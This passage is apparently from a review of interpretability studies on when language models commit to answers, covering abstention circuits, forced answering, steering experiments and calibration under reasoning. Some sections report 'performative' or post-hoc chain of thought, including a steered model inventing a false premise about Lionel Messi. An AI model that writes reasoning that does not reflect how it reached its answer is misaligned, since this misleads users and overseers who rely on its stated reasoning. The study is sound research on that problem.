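Nguyen and colleagues measured the choice at the point just before the first token. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a prompt x, the commit-abstain margin is

Δ(x) = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

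A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. At temperature 1, this made the top answering token about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the top abstaining token.

They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern things nobody knows, such as future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require facts from several documents, one of which is missing. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the full reply answered or declined. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer but went on to decline.

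The table shows five of the models, with figures averaged over the three sets:

| Model | AUROC | Unanswerable, but margin favours answering | Answerable, but margin favours declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.82 | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 21% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 26% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.87 | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 41% | 25% |
| Average of all ten | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

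The margin helps distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. It favoured declining on answerable questions about as often, so the models had no overall bias towards answering. Individually, Qwen 3.5 9B favoured declining and Ministral 3 14B favoured answering.

The paper's two case studies show that the 27% is not a hallucination rate, because Nguyen and colleagues count some reasonable replies as failures to abstain. One question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ classes it as unanswerable, but Llama 3B reasonably replied that data sharing and patient engagement can. The other question is which party had many key figures return to parliament, although the passage says only that many of Labour's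 did not. Ministral 3B corrected the false assumption by replying that Labour's key figures did not return.

### Dividing the margin among components

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a block that processes the information at each token. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the network computes the final scores from that total. If one treats the last rescaling step as fixed, the margin is a sum:

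Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K components, positive if they favour answering and negative if they favour abstaining, and κ covers the few terms that don't come from any component. On the multiple sclerosis question, the margin was 7.94 and a single MLP in layer 19 contributed 8.27, so everything else added up to −0.33. This doesn't prove that Llama would have abstained without that MLP, because later components respond to its output.

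A component can make a large contribution that is the same for every question, so Nguyen and colleagues used gates to find the components that affect the decision. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component's output, and they gave one to each of 72 to 87 candidate components per model. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. From those trained values, they ran two separate rounds of further training, one with added pressure for the gates to open and one with added pressure for them to close.

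The gate of an irrelevant component closes under pressure to close and opens under pressure to open. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups together form the circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). The circuit's contributions alone reproduced the sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases.

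The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" can mislead, because the gates depend on how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes the model toward answering. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate separates the two kinds of question better. By the same logic, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it pushes the model toward abstaining exactly when the model should abstain.

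This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models switched from declining to answering in 31.7% of cases and from answering to declining in only 3.4%.

### Early layers and late layers

The components that promote commitment tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. In the first 70% of the layers, they outnumbered the abstention-promoting components in all ten models, by ratios from 1.2 in Gemma 3 4B to 7.3 in Llama 3.2 3B. Over the whole network, the two groups were about equal in number.

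The running total of the margin is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues compared unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined with ones that they answered. In both groups, the margin built up in favour of answering through the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply for the questions the models declined, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers for those they answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention acts as a late correction that is often too weak.

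However, the sum counts only each component's direct effect on the final scores. An early component may detect an unfamiliar name but affect the scores only through later components. The features that Ferrando and colleagues studied already separated known from unknown names in the middle layers. The network may therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar well before this raises the score of "I" or "Unfortunately".

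Another experiment points to the middle layers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether a name was real or fictional, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the difference in Qwen3-4B's internal activity between the two versions over 64 pairs. Adding this difference in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, including on questions about real things, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. The effects were nearly the same with reasoning mode on and off, so they are not limited to immediate answers.

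### Strengthening abstention

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the margin still favoured answering:

| Model | Unchanged | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 37.9% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
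| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 10.8% |
| Average of all ten | 29.6% | 19.7% | 26.3% |

Tripling the output lowered the share in every model, and by more than half in Qwen 3.5 4B and Phi-4 mini. This supports the abstention label on average, despite the problem with individual components. But tripling the output also raised the share of answerable questions on which the margin favoured declining, from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models made about one more mistaken refusal for every unsupported answer they avoided, so the change made them more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

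Strengthening the abstention components by a factor of 1,000 returned every model except the two Gemmas almost to where it started, whereas extreme strengthening of the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated mistaken refusals. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention components are too weak to guarantee abstention on their own. But so large a factor outweighs nearly every other signal in the network, including those from the question. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so a damaged network that favoured an arbitrary token would almost always count as answering, which would produce the same contrast.

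The circuit contains information that the final margin loses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to answer, and accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. Classifiers trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit averaged 69.4%. Most of the gain came from fewer mistaken refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Unsupported answers fell less, from 29.6% to about 25%, as calculated from the accuracy figures and the test's equal split between answerable and unanswerable questions.

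### How strong is the signal?

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can answer a question even when its internal activity indicates that the question is unanswerable. The study gave models questions about passages that didn't always contain the answer. A simple classifier could often tell from the network's activity at the first token whether the passage contained the answer. The models could also use this information when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD 2.0, this hint raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for spotting unanswerable questions from 37 to 92 out of 100.

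A classifier may, however, pick up the wording of a question instead of the model's assessment of it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five models and two sets of questions. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones that are often philosophical. CREPE consists of real questions from the website Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The figures are AUROCs for telling the good questions from the bad ones:

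| What the classifier used | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Only the words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |

Much of the near-perfect result on SelfAware could therefore come from wording. The internal signal still outperforms wording on CREPE but is only moderately reliable. Wording may also have helped the circuit classifier, whose accuracy rose by about 22 points on KUQ but only 8 on SQuAD 2.0.

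Wagner also found that the internal signal for unanswerable questions barely distinguished right from wrong answers to answerable questions, so it is not a general warning of error. Nguyen and colleagues likewise limit their account to unanswerable questions, which have no right answer to which the model could have assigned a high probability.

### Before the first word

The margin exists before the model has written anything, so snowballing can't explain why a model answers an unanswerable question, though it could still affect the details that follow. Nguyen and colleagues use "early" to mean the early layers in the computation of a single token, not early in the text.

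The results also suggest that lacking any sign of a problem is not the only reason models answer these questions, since the margin was lower on average when a question was unanswerable. But an average doesn't show that the sign was present each time the model answered, and the classifier's modest effect on unsupported answers suggests that it was often weak or missing. The experiments also don't show why the balance between answering and declining is where it is, though training that rewards guessing could have set it.

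Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, so the order of the layers may differ in frontier models. The first token predicts well what an undisturbed model will do, but changing it often fails to change the rest of the reply. When Kazei changed Qwen3-1.7B's internal activity so that every reply opened like a refusal, only about a third became full refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the internal activity gave the same result. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of strengthening abstention by the margin alone, so the effect on full replies may be smaller than the drop from 29.6% to 19.7%.

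## Stopping the reasoning part-way to see when the answer is fixed

Nguyen and colleagues measured the network just before it produced its first word. A model that writes a chain of thought may produce hundreds or thousands of tokens after that point, and its answer could become fixed at any of them. Thoria and colleagues tried to infer when this happens from token probabilities. A more direct method is to cut the reasoning off part-way and make the model answer.

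### Forced answering

This method is called forced answering. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They let a model reason and answer as usual, then split its reasoning into sentences. They gave the model the question again with none of those sentences, added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and recorded its answer. They repeated this with the first sentence included, then the first two, and so on until all the reasoning was included.

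Suppose the reasoning on a multiple-choice question has ten sentences of 40 tokens each, and forced answering gives this trajectory:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | D | B | B | B | C | C | C | C | C |

With no reasoning, the model would have answered B. It switches to C after the sixth sentence and stays there, so the last four sentences, or 160 tokens, come after the last change. The single D is a brief flip. Datta and colleagues saw about two such flips per multiple-choice question in the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, so they also calculated a smoothed trajectory, which accepts a new answer only when it has lasted several sentences.

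They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. These averages combine four very different tasks:

| Task | Answer changed | Answer changed, smoothed | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 41% | 33% | 867 |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 81% | 77% | 1,193 |
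| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 2% | 1% | 856 |

The paper's title fits the results on tool choice but not those on maths problems, where the model's final answer usually differed from the one it would have given at the start. The token averages seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed. If so, the tool-choice average of 856 tokens comes from about a dozen of 1,000 questions. Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, where 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer.

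An answer fixed from the start is not a problem if it is correct. A model that has to pick the capital of France from four cities should give the same answer at every cut, and the main results don't separate the early answers that were right from those that were wrong. The text after the last change of answer may also still be useful. If a model checks its answer and finds it correct, the answer stays the same and the check looks redundant, but the same check might have caught a mistake on another question. When Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to stop Qwen3-4B once its answer seemed settled, they could save about 500 tokens per question while losing less than 2% in accuracy. This suggests that most of the later text was unnecessary, but some of it was still correcting errors.

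### Reading the answer without interrupting

A model forced to answer part-way through its reasoning may make a guess that it would not otherwise have settled on. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answering with a classifier that predicts the final answer from the network's internal activity while the reasoning continues. The study also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the partial reasoning had indicated an answer yet. It tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

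On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the classifier and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, well before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the classifier's accuracy rose than Gemini's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions Gemini's accuracy rose almost as fast as the classifier's. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between the two benchmarks.

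Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is internally confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. Such reasoning may not be a show, because checking a likely answer would look the same from outside. In 215 of 522 MMLU replies by DeepSeek-R1, the classifier gave the same answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in those replies as in the others. Expressions of doubt therefore had some connection with internal uncertainty, although the researchers found that neither consistently came first.

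A high early reading can reflect a strong leaning that the model later reverses. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. As it went through the options, the classifier's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began to consider the differences between the versions, and both its text and the classifier's prediction switched to another answer.

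Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, needed no trained classifier. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and required a reply of several lines ending in a verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each P is the total probability of the set phrases that would give that answer at that point. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability shared between the two answers. They dated the model's commitment to the first token at which the eventual answer led by at least 2 and after which it never lost the lead. (They could not simply restart the model and let it continue. With greedy decoding it would write the same text again and reach the same answer, whether or not it had settled on anything.)

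On average, the commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. For the sums, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens and the preference settled 17 tokens earlier, around token 26. A model that added the numbers correctly and then had to finish the required lines would also produce such a lead. The result is more surprising for a variant that asked whether one sum was larger than another, where the preference settled after only five or six tokens and accuracy was 84%. Eight wrong answers met the definition of commitment, with an average lead of about 19 tokens. In a stricter replication with cleaner replies, the leads were shorter but still positive.

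### Changing the answer before the reasoning

Neither a forced answer nor an internal reading shows that the model fits its reasoning to the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this by pushing the network towards the opposite answer. They used five small Gemma and Qwen models and four sets of yes-or-no questions. On half of the questions in each set, they averaged the network's activity at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions that would end in "yes" and in "no". The difference between the averages gave them a direction, which they used to predict answers to the other half. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

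| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC for predicting the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement anachronistic? | 75% | 87% | 1.00 |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 78% | 89% | 0.78 |
| Is the behaviour acceptable? | 87% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 80% | 87% | 0.96 |

In all five models, the prediction was weakest for logical deduction, where one would expect reasoning to matter most. But predictability doesn't prove that the answer was already decided. Even when a model works out its answer while reasoning, that answer depends on the question, so earlier activity that encodes the right features of the question could predict it. On the anachronism questions, the final answers were almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began, yet reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points.

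Cox and colleagues then added the "yes" or "no" direction to the network's activity as the model reasoned. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. In one case, the unaltered model judged a sentence about Lionel Messi correctly, but when pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

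Ignorance is a poor explanation for the Messi claim, since the same model had just stated a true premise on the same question. The experiment supports the idea that a model can invent reasons for an answer it is being pushed towards. It is weaker evidence about when the answer is fixed, because the researchers applied the push at every token of the reasoning and the answer, so the push could also have directly affected the false premise or the final letter. A cleaner experiment would apply the push only before the first word. The method also had little effect on a reasoning model they tried.

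They also replaced the reasoning in correct replies. Replacing it with "..." changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models had needed little reasoning to reach those answers, but they still changed them when the text supported a different answer.

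### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

If a model fixes its answer before it reasons, the reasoning may be worse even when the answer is right. Gai and colleagues looked for this effect in two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They cut each chain of thought at eleven checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer several times at each one. They measured the model's confidence at each checkpoint as the share of those answers that matched its final answer.

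They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and position in the reasoning. It is 1 if confidence rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if it has no upward or downward trend. They classed reasoning with a correlation below 0.4 as prematurely confident. A second model, o3-mini, broke the reasoning into single statements and marked logical flaws, such as misreadings, contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The average number of flaws per reply was:

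| Test | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long stories and puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA and small on GPQA and MuSR. It also appears among correct answers, so wrong answers don't account for all of it. On CSQA, o3-mini found at least one flaw in 10.0% of the correct replies that were prematurely confident and 4.8% of the other correct replies. On GPQA, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%.

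The correlation measures the shape of the trajectory, so it can misclassify individual cases. A model whose agreement starts at 90% and rises by one point at each checkpoint has a correlation of 1 and counts as gradual, although its answer was nearly fixed at the start. If a model's agreement is zero at the first ten checkpoints and 100% at the last, the correlation is only 0.5. That passes the 0.4 threshold but would fail some of the higher thresholds Gai and colleagues also tried, even though the model settled as late as it could.

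The flaw counts also depend on an imperfect judge. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked which ideas a man called James might not like. It reasons that James would probably favour option D, then answers A. Gai and colleagues present this as a contradiction, but it makes sense to rule out an option James would favour. In another example, the model does contradict its reasoning. Asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, it writes that murder leads to jail and does not prevent it, then answers "go to jail".

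Even with a perfect judge, this would still be a correlation. An ambiguous question might lead a model both to guess early and to argue badly, in which case making it settle later would not improve the argument. To find out whether settling early is the cause, an experimenter has to change when the model settles and see how its answers change.

### Training a model to settle later

Gai and colleagues did this by adding a term to the reward in reinforcement learning. For each chain of thought, they forced answers at six checkpoints and weighted the agreement at these checkpoints by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, in order. They subtracted a small multiple of the total from the usual training signal, which penalised agreement early in the reasoning and rewarded it late.

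For this purpose, they measured agreement with the known correct answer, not with the model's own final answer. That changes what the term penalises:

| Forced answers over the six checkpoints | Weighted total | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong three times, then right three times | −0.9 | Bonus |
| Right throughout | 0 | None |
| Wrong throughout | 0 | None |
| Right three times, then wrong three times | 0.9 | Penalty |

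The new term mainly favours reasoning that moves from a wrong answer to the right one. It adds no penalty when a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and never changes it, although this is the most harmful kind of early commitment. Only the ordinary reward for the final answer penalises this failure.

The largest gains came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 936 from 467, 55 and 524, for example, it could write (467 + 524) − 55. "Hard" in the table refers to a version with larger numbers:

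| Trained model | Test | Ordinary reward | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, easy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, hard | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Science questions | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard maths problems | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025, at least one of 64 attempts right | 36.7% | 43.3% |

On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the gain is from 11 problems to 13, which could easily be chance. The gain on the hard Countdown puzzles is far too large to be chance, although an appendix lists the accuracy under the ordinary reward as about 30%, which would make the gain smaller. The share of replies with a flaw on those puzzles also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5% overall and from 23.5% to 9.2% among correct answers.

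The two versions of each model had the same starting point and training questions, so the added term caused the gains, not differences between questions. It is less certain that the term worked by reducing early commitment, because it also gave the model more information about the correct answer. The ordinary reward gives nothing for a failed attempt, but the added term gives credit if the model had the right answer late in its reasoning and then lost it. To check whether this explained the gains, Gai and colleagues applied the term only to attempts that ended correctly. Accuracy on the hard puzzles still rose by 24 points, compared with 42 for the full method. This is the best evidence that the timing of the answer matters, though a model could also earn the bonus by answering badly when cut off early, without changing how it reasons.

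Ordinary rewards don't reliably remove the problem. During training on Countdown, some versions of the model stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. When Gai and colleagues told one of these to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, while a version that had kept its reasoning solved 98. They argue that training can reinforce gradual reasoning only if the model already produces some, which it rarely does on hard puzzles.

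They also found more premature confidence in larger base models, before any reinforcement learning. This need not be a defect, since larger models may simply know more of the answers. Boppana and colleagues suggest this explanation for why they could read the final answer earlier in larger models.

### Can longer reasoning lock in an error?

If a model starts with a wrong answer and each sentence makes the next one more likely to agree, more reasoning could make it surer without making it more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) calls this hypothesis lock-in. In the paper's mathematical model, a language model draws an initial hypothesis, writes reasoning conditioned on it, and reports higher confidence the more consistent that reasoning is. If the initial hypothesis is right 60% of the time, accuracy stays at 60% however long the reasoning is, while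 confidence keeps rising.

That conclusion follows from the assumption that the model never revises its hypothesis, so it needs an experiment. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. Four prompts asked for increasing amounts of reasoning, and the model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence in the table is accuracy plus the reported gap:

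| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 74% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Hiremath and Hiremath emphasise the last column, where calibration is worst after brief reasoning. But the calibration error averages absolute differences, so it can't be smaller than the gap for the same answers. An error of 0.04 and a gap of 0.49 can't both be right unless they come from different answers.

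The gap between confidence and accuracy is easier to interpret, and it was half as large with the most reasoning as with none. Accuracy rose by 28 points, while confidence barely moved because it was near its maximum from the start. Only the step from brief to step-by-step reasoning looks like lock-in, because confidence rose slightly and accuracy fell. However, each condition had only 40 to 50 usable answers. Across the whole study, which also included a larger Llama model without reasoning, only 42% of responses were usable. Some wrong answers recurred when the model reasoned briefly, but a false belief would also make the model repeat a wrong answer.

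A larger study gives the worry more support. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five sets of questions, each with a single right answer. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident as the researchers increased the amount of reasoning, especially on questions they got wrong. Selection may explain part of this increase. If more reasoning corrects the easier mistakes, questions that mislead a model completely will make up a larger share of those it still gets wrong.

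Mei and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in its finished reasoning and then rate its confidence in the answer again. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where it helped, the model could find reasons for doubt in its own text that it had not used in the first rating, so its high confidence was not due only to a lack of knowledge.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at different points, they found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. This held even on factual questions where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, so the improvement can't have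 come only from getting more answers right.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a more direct measure of whether a model's starting view biases its later reasoning. A rational reasoner's belief should already account for everything it can foresee, so its starting belief should not predict which way it will move. If a model's forecasts that start at 70% end at 80% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 20%, its reasoning tends to strengthen its initial belief. The study found this pattern in several families of models when they forecast events, judged online debates and assessed research papers. In forecasting, where the outcomes are known, a stronger pattern went with lower accuracy. Such movement isn't always a mistake, since a forecaster should raise its 70% forecasts if those events happen 80% of the time. But the link with lower accuracy suggests that these models were mostly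 not correcting excessive caution.

### Questions with several solutions

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found that long reasoning made models less overconfident, but on a different kind of task, in which the model must find every solution. In one set of problems, the model must list all the subsets of some numbers that add up to a target. For example, three subsets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 6: 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 1 + 2 + 3. A model that lists two of them has a recall of 67%. In the other set, the model must list all the course timetables that avoid clashes. The two sets contain 1,700 problems, and the researchers computed every solution in advance.

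Guan and colleagues compared three pairs of models: Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, which they compared with its recall. On the timetables, all three short-reasoning models had calibration errors above 0.78. Long reasoning lowered the error by at least 0.18. It brought o4-mini's below 0.10, but the open models' errors remained above 0.56. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the timetables.

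Confidence and recall are slightly different quantities. A model that finds nine of ten solutions has a recall of 90%, but the probability that its list is complete is zero. Someone who asks the model for its confidence in the list can't tell whether the number refers to the share of solutions found or the probability that the list is complete. The distinction hardly matters for the worst results, because a model that finds a tenth of the solutions should not be highly confident in either sense.

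The most useful test varied only how long the same model reasoned. Guan and colleagues stopped the long reasoning at set points by inserting the marker that ends it, then recorded the model's list of solutions and its confidence. With more rounds of reflection, recall rose and confidence fell. Adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" to a short reply also produced more correct solutions, much as a single "Wait" had helped models correct the errors that Tsui planted. Changing the temperature made little difference, which is evidence against decoding as the main cause.

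Guan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to cognitive rigidity, the hypothesis that a model's reasoning settles too soon on a narrow set of paths. Their behavioural evidence is mixed. When asked to reconsider, short-reasoning models found fewer new solutions than long-reasoning models did, but the rate was 3% or less for both. They describe short-reasoning models as very poor at correcting errors, yet DeepSeek-V3 corrected 98.9% of its errors on the timetables, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

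They looked for evidence inside the model by measuring attention entropy, which is higher when the model draws on many earlier tokens and lower when it concentrates on a few. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, entropy was higher with long reasoning than with short reasoning, which they interpret as broader exploration. In the deepest layers it was higher with short reasoning, which they take as a sign that short reasoning ends in uncertainty and also count as support for the hypothesis. The comparison covers only one model writing two different kinds of text, and a model can attend to many tokens without considering many solutions.

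Pooling answers from separate attempts is more informative. When the researchers combined the solutions from 32 runs of Qwen3-8B, recall on the timetables rose from 10% to 50%. The model could produce many solutions that any single run missed, so inability can't explain all the omissions. Each run may have settled on a narrow path, as the hypothesis holds, or stopped listing solutions too soon.

### Does the task explain the disagreement?

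The kind of question probably explains some of it. When a model is listing solutions, further reasoning can turn up one it had missed, which proves the earlier list was incomplete and is a good reason for the model to lower its confidence. On a question with one answer, a model that reasons wrongly may never find such proof, and each step that agrees with its earlier reasoning can look like further support.

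But the task can't be the whole explanation, because *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found better calibration on questions with one answer too. The apparent conflict with *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* is also smaller than the titles suggest, because overconfidence fell when the models reasoned more in both that study and Guan and colleagues'.

The choice of measure also matters, because longer reasoning can make a model less overconfident overall but more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right after brief reasoning, with 90% confidence in the right answers and 80% in the wrong ones. After long reasoning, it gets 80 right, with 97% confidence in the right answers and 95% in the wrong ones. The gap between average confidence and accuracy falls from 35 points to about 17, but a user would find the remaining errors harder to spot.

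The studies also differ in what they varied. Mei and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning within reasoning models, Hiremath and Hiremath changed the prompt, and Guan and colleagues mostly compared models with different training. The subset problems would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could ask the same model to find one subset in half the trials and all of them in the other half, stop the reasoning at the same points, and record confidence each time. If confidence in wrong answers rose only when the model was looking for a single subset, the task would be the cause.

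## Hiding a model's first answer from it

Forced answering shows when a model's answer stops changing, but not whether the answer itself keeps the model from switching to another. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested this by asking a model the same question twice and either showing or hiding its first answer the second time.

### The same question with one thing changed

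In the main test, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. The model replied with only the letter of its choice. For its second attempt, the researchers either left that letter in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

They also invented an adviser, which they described to Gemma as another language model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. Inventing it let them set its answers and accuracy. Its answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or was replaced with the same "xx" placeholder, so that it gave no usable advice. Gemma answered every question in all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

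A language model has no record of its first answer outside the text, so the researchers could measure its confidence in that answer and then remove the answer. This would not work on people, who remember what they have just chosen. The question, the advice and the model's knowledge were the same whether the first answer was visible or hidden, so a knowledge gap can't explain a difference between the two versions. The first answer also came without any reasoning, so it gave Gemma no information that it couldn't work out again from the question.

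These are the shares of trials in which Gemma changed its answer:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% can be calculated from the other figures in its column. The row without advice is the simplest test, because Gemma received no new information between its two attempts. It still changed some answers when its first answer was hidden, but none when its first answer was shown. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a psychology term for people's tendency to favour an option more once they have chosen it.

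The bias also affected Gemma's confidence. The researchers calculated its confidence in its first choice from the rescaled probabilities of the two letters, then compared it with an ideal reasoner's. Without advice, an ideal reasoner's confidence would not change, but Gemma's was too high by an average of 0.001 when its answer was hidden and 0.210 when it was visible. Showing Gemma its own answer therefore added about 21 percentage points.

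### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

Opposing advice should lower a model's confidence by an amount that depends on how reliable the adviser is. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. At that rate, the model in the example would lose 43 points, end at 37% and switch to A. When advice agreed with its first answer, Gemma gave it only about 1.1 times the proper weight.

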